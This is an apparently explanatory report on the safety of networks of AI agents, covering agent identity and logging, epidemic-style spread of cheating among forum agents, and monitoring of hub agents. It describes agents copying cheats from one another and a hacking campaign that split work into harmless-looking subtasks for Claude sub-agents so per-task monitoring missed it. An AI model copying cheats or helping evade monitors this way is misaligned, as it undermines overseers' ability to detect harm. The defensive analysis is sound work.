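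Work on identifiers for agents was still at an early stage in 2026. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). At NIST, the US standards institute, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*. Booth (2026) followed in October with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that develops internet standards. One session covered tracing delegation and interactions between agents.

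Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. If agents shop, write and bank for their users, a record of what the agents do is largely a record of what the users do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such a record for surveillance. Businesses also have secrets to protect, and some model providers already promise them that they won't keep logs.

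Detailed logs cost money to store and take expertise to analyse, although *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents, unlike people, can record their activities automatically. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can avoid the logging system entirely. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if identifier logs leak, attackers could learn which agents are the most valuable targets and which websites to infect to reach them.

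Much of the test doesn't require such sensitive data. The regular network requires only the average degree. The null model requires a table of how many agents have each combination of author count and reader count, which the operator could publish without naming anyone. An account with 5,000 readers would still be easy to recognise, so the table should group the largest accounts together. Only the comparison with the forum's actual links requires the full map, and the operator could run that comparison privately and publish the result.

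### Mapping the network or improving the model

Hammond and colleagues include network effects among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. They argue that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a network. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%.

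That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which someone testing a single rewrite could easily dismiss as minor. But the same numbers are also a reason to improve the model. If each rewrite lost only 1%, about 89% of the answers would still be correct after eight rewrites. Matching that with the original model would require shortening the chain from eight rewrites to one.

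Passaro and colleagues want researchers to map who interacts with whom as well as test the agents themselves. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agrees that testing single agents is not enough and criticizes developers for publishing evaluations with almost no tests of groups of agents. One of his examples is an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude. The hackers split the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate sub-agents, so monitoring the individual tasks did not detect it.

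The opposing view is that developers gain more by testing and improving the model. A model that never copies a cheat is safe on every network, including those that nobody has mapped. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this in Vaid's experiments, where it copied no cheat in 84 cases. Anderson also acknowledges that the spread of harmful ideas between agents, in the form Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, is currently easy to mitigate.

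Even then, the number of clean cases a tester needs depends on the network. If the 84 cases are independent, the copying rate could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Suppose an agent that picks up cheating from the forum has 50 readers on average. At a copying rate of 3.5%, each cheating agent would convert an average of 1.75 others, and cheating would spread. To rule this out, a tester must show that the rate is below 2%, which takes about 150 clean cases. With 10 readers instead of 50, about 30 clean cases would be enough. A tester therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how many readers such agents have before declaring a model safe.

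Improving the model also does little against a takeover in the naming game, because an agent that switches to its neighbours' word is doing what it should. Passaro and colleagues point out that the attacker only needs to place ordinary, stubborn agents in well-connected positions and does not have to corrupt any agent or message.

It makes sense to measure the responses first, since doing so requires only a rough range of degrees, not a full map of the network. If agents refuse the malicious advice however many of their contacts repeat it, the operator can spend the rest of the budget elsewhere. The map is worth making if agents sometimes give in, or if giving in is normally right.

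### Watching and protecting hubs

An operator with a map of the network can concentrate on a few agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend focusing monitoring on the most critical nodes and links, and Baumann and Starnini expect an audit to work best if it starts with the hubs when some agents have far more links than others. In the earlier example of 990 agents with 4 links each and 10 hubs with 200, making the hubs immune would raise the epidemic threshold from about 0.014 to about 0.38 by the standard formula (or from about 0.04 to about 0.48 if two agents can share at most one link). Making ten ordinary agents immune instead would hardly change the threshold.

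Protecting the hubs with a monitor adds a single point of failure if the monitor has to approve every post. A breakdown then stops the hubs from posting, and an attacker who takes control of the monitor decides what thousands of agents read. If the monitor only reads the hubs' posts, the forum carries on even if the monitor breaks down. A monitor that runs on the same model as the hubs may also be vulnerable to the same attack, so Anderson recommends a different model, ideally from another family.

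The agents with the most links are not always the right ones to protect. Hammond and colleagues note that the lines most likely to bring down a power grid are not necessarily the largest or most heavily loaded. On the forum, an agent with 50 readers may matter more than one with 500 if it is the only link between two large groups. Hubs can also change from day to day, as on Moltbook, so the operator would have to keep using recent feed records to update the list of agents to protect.
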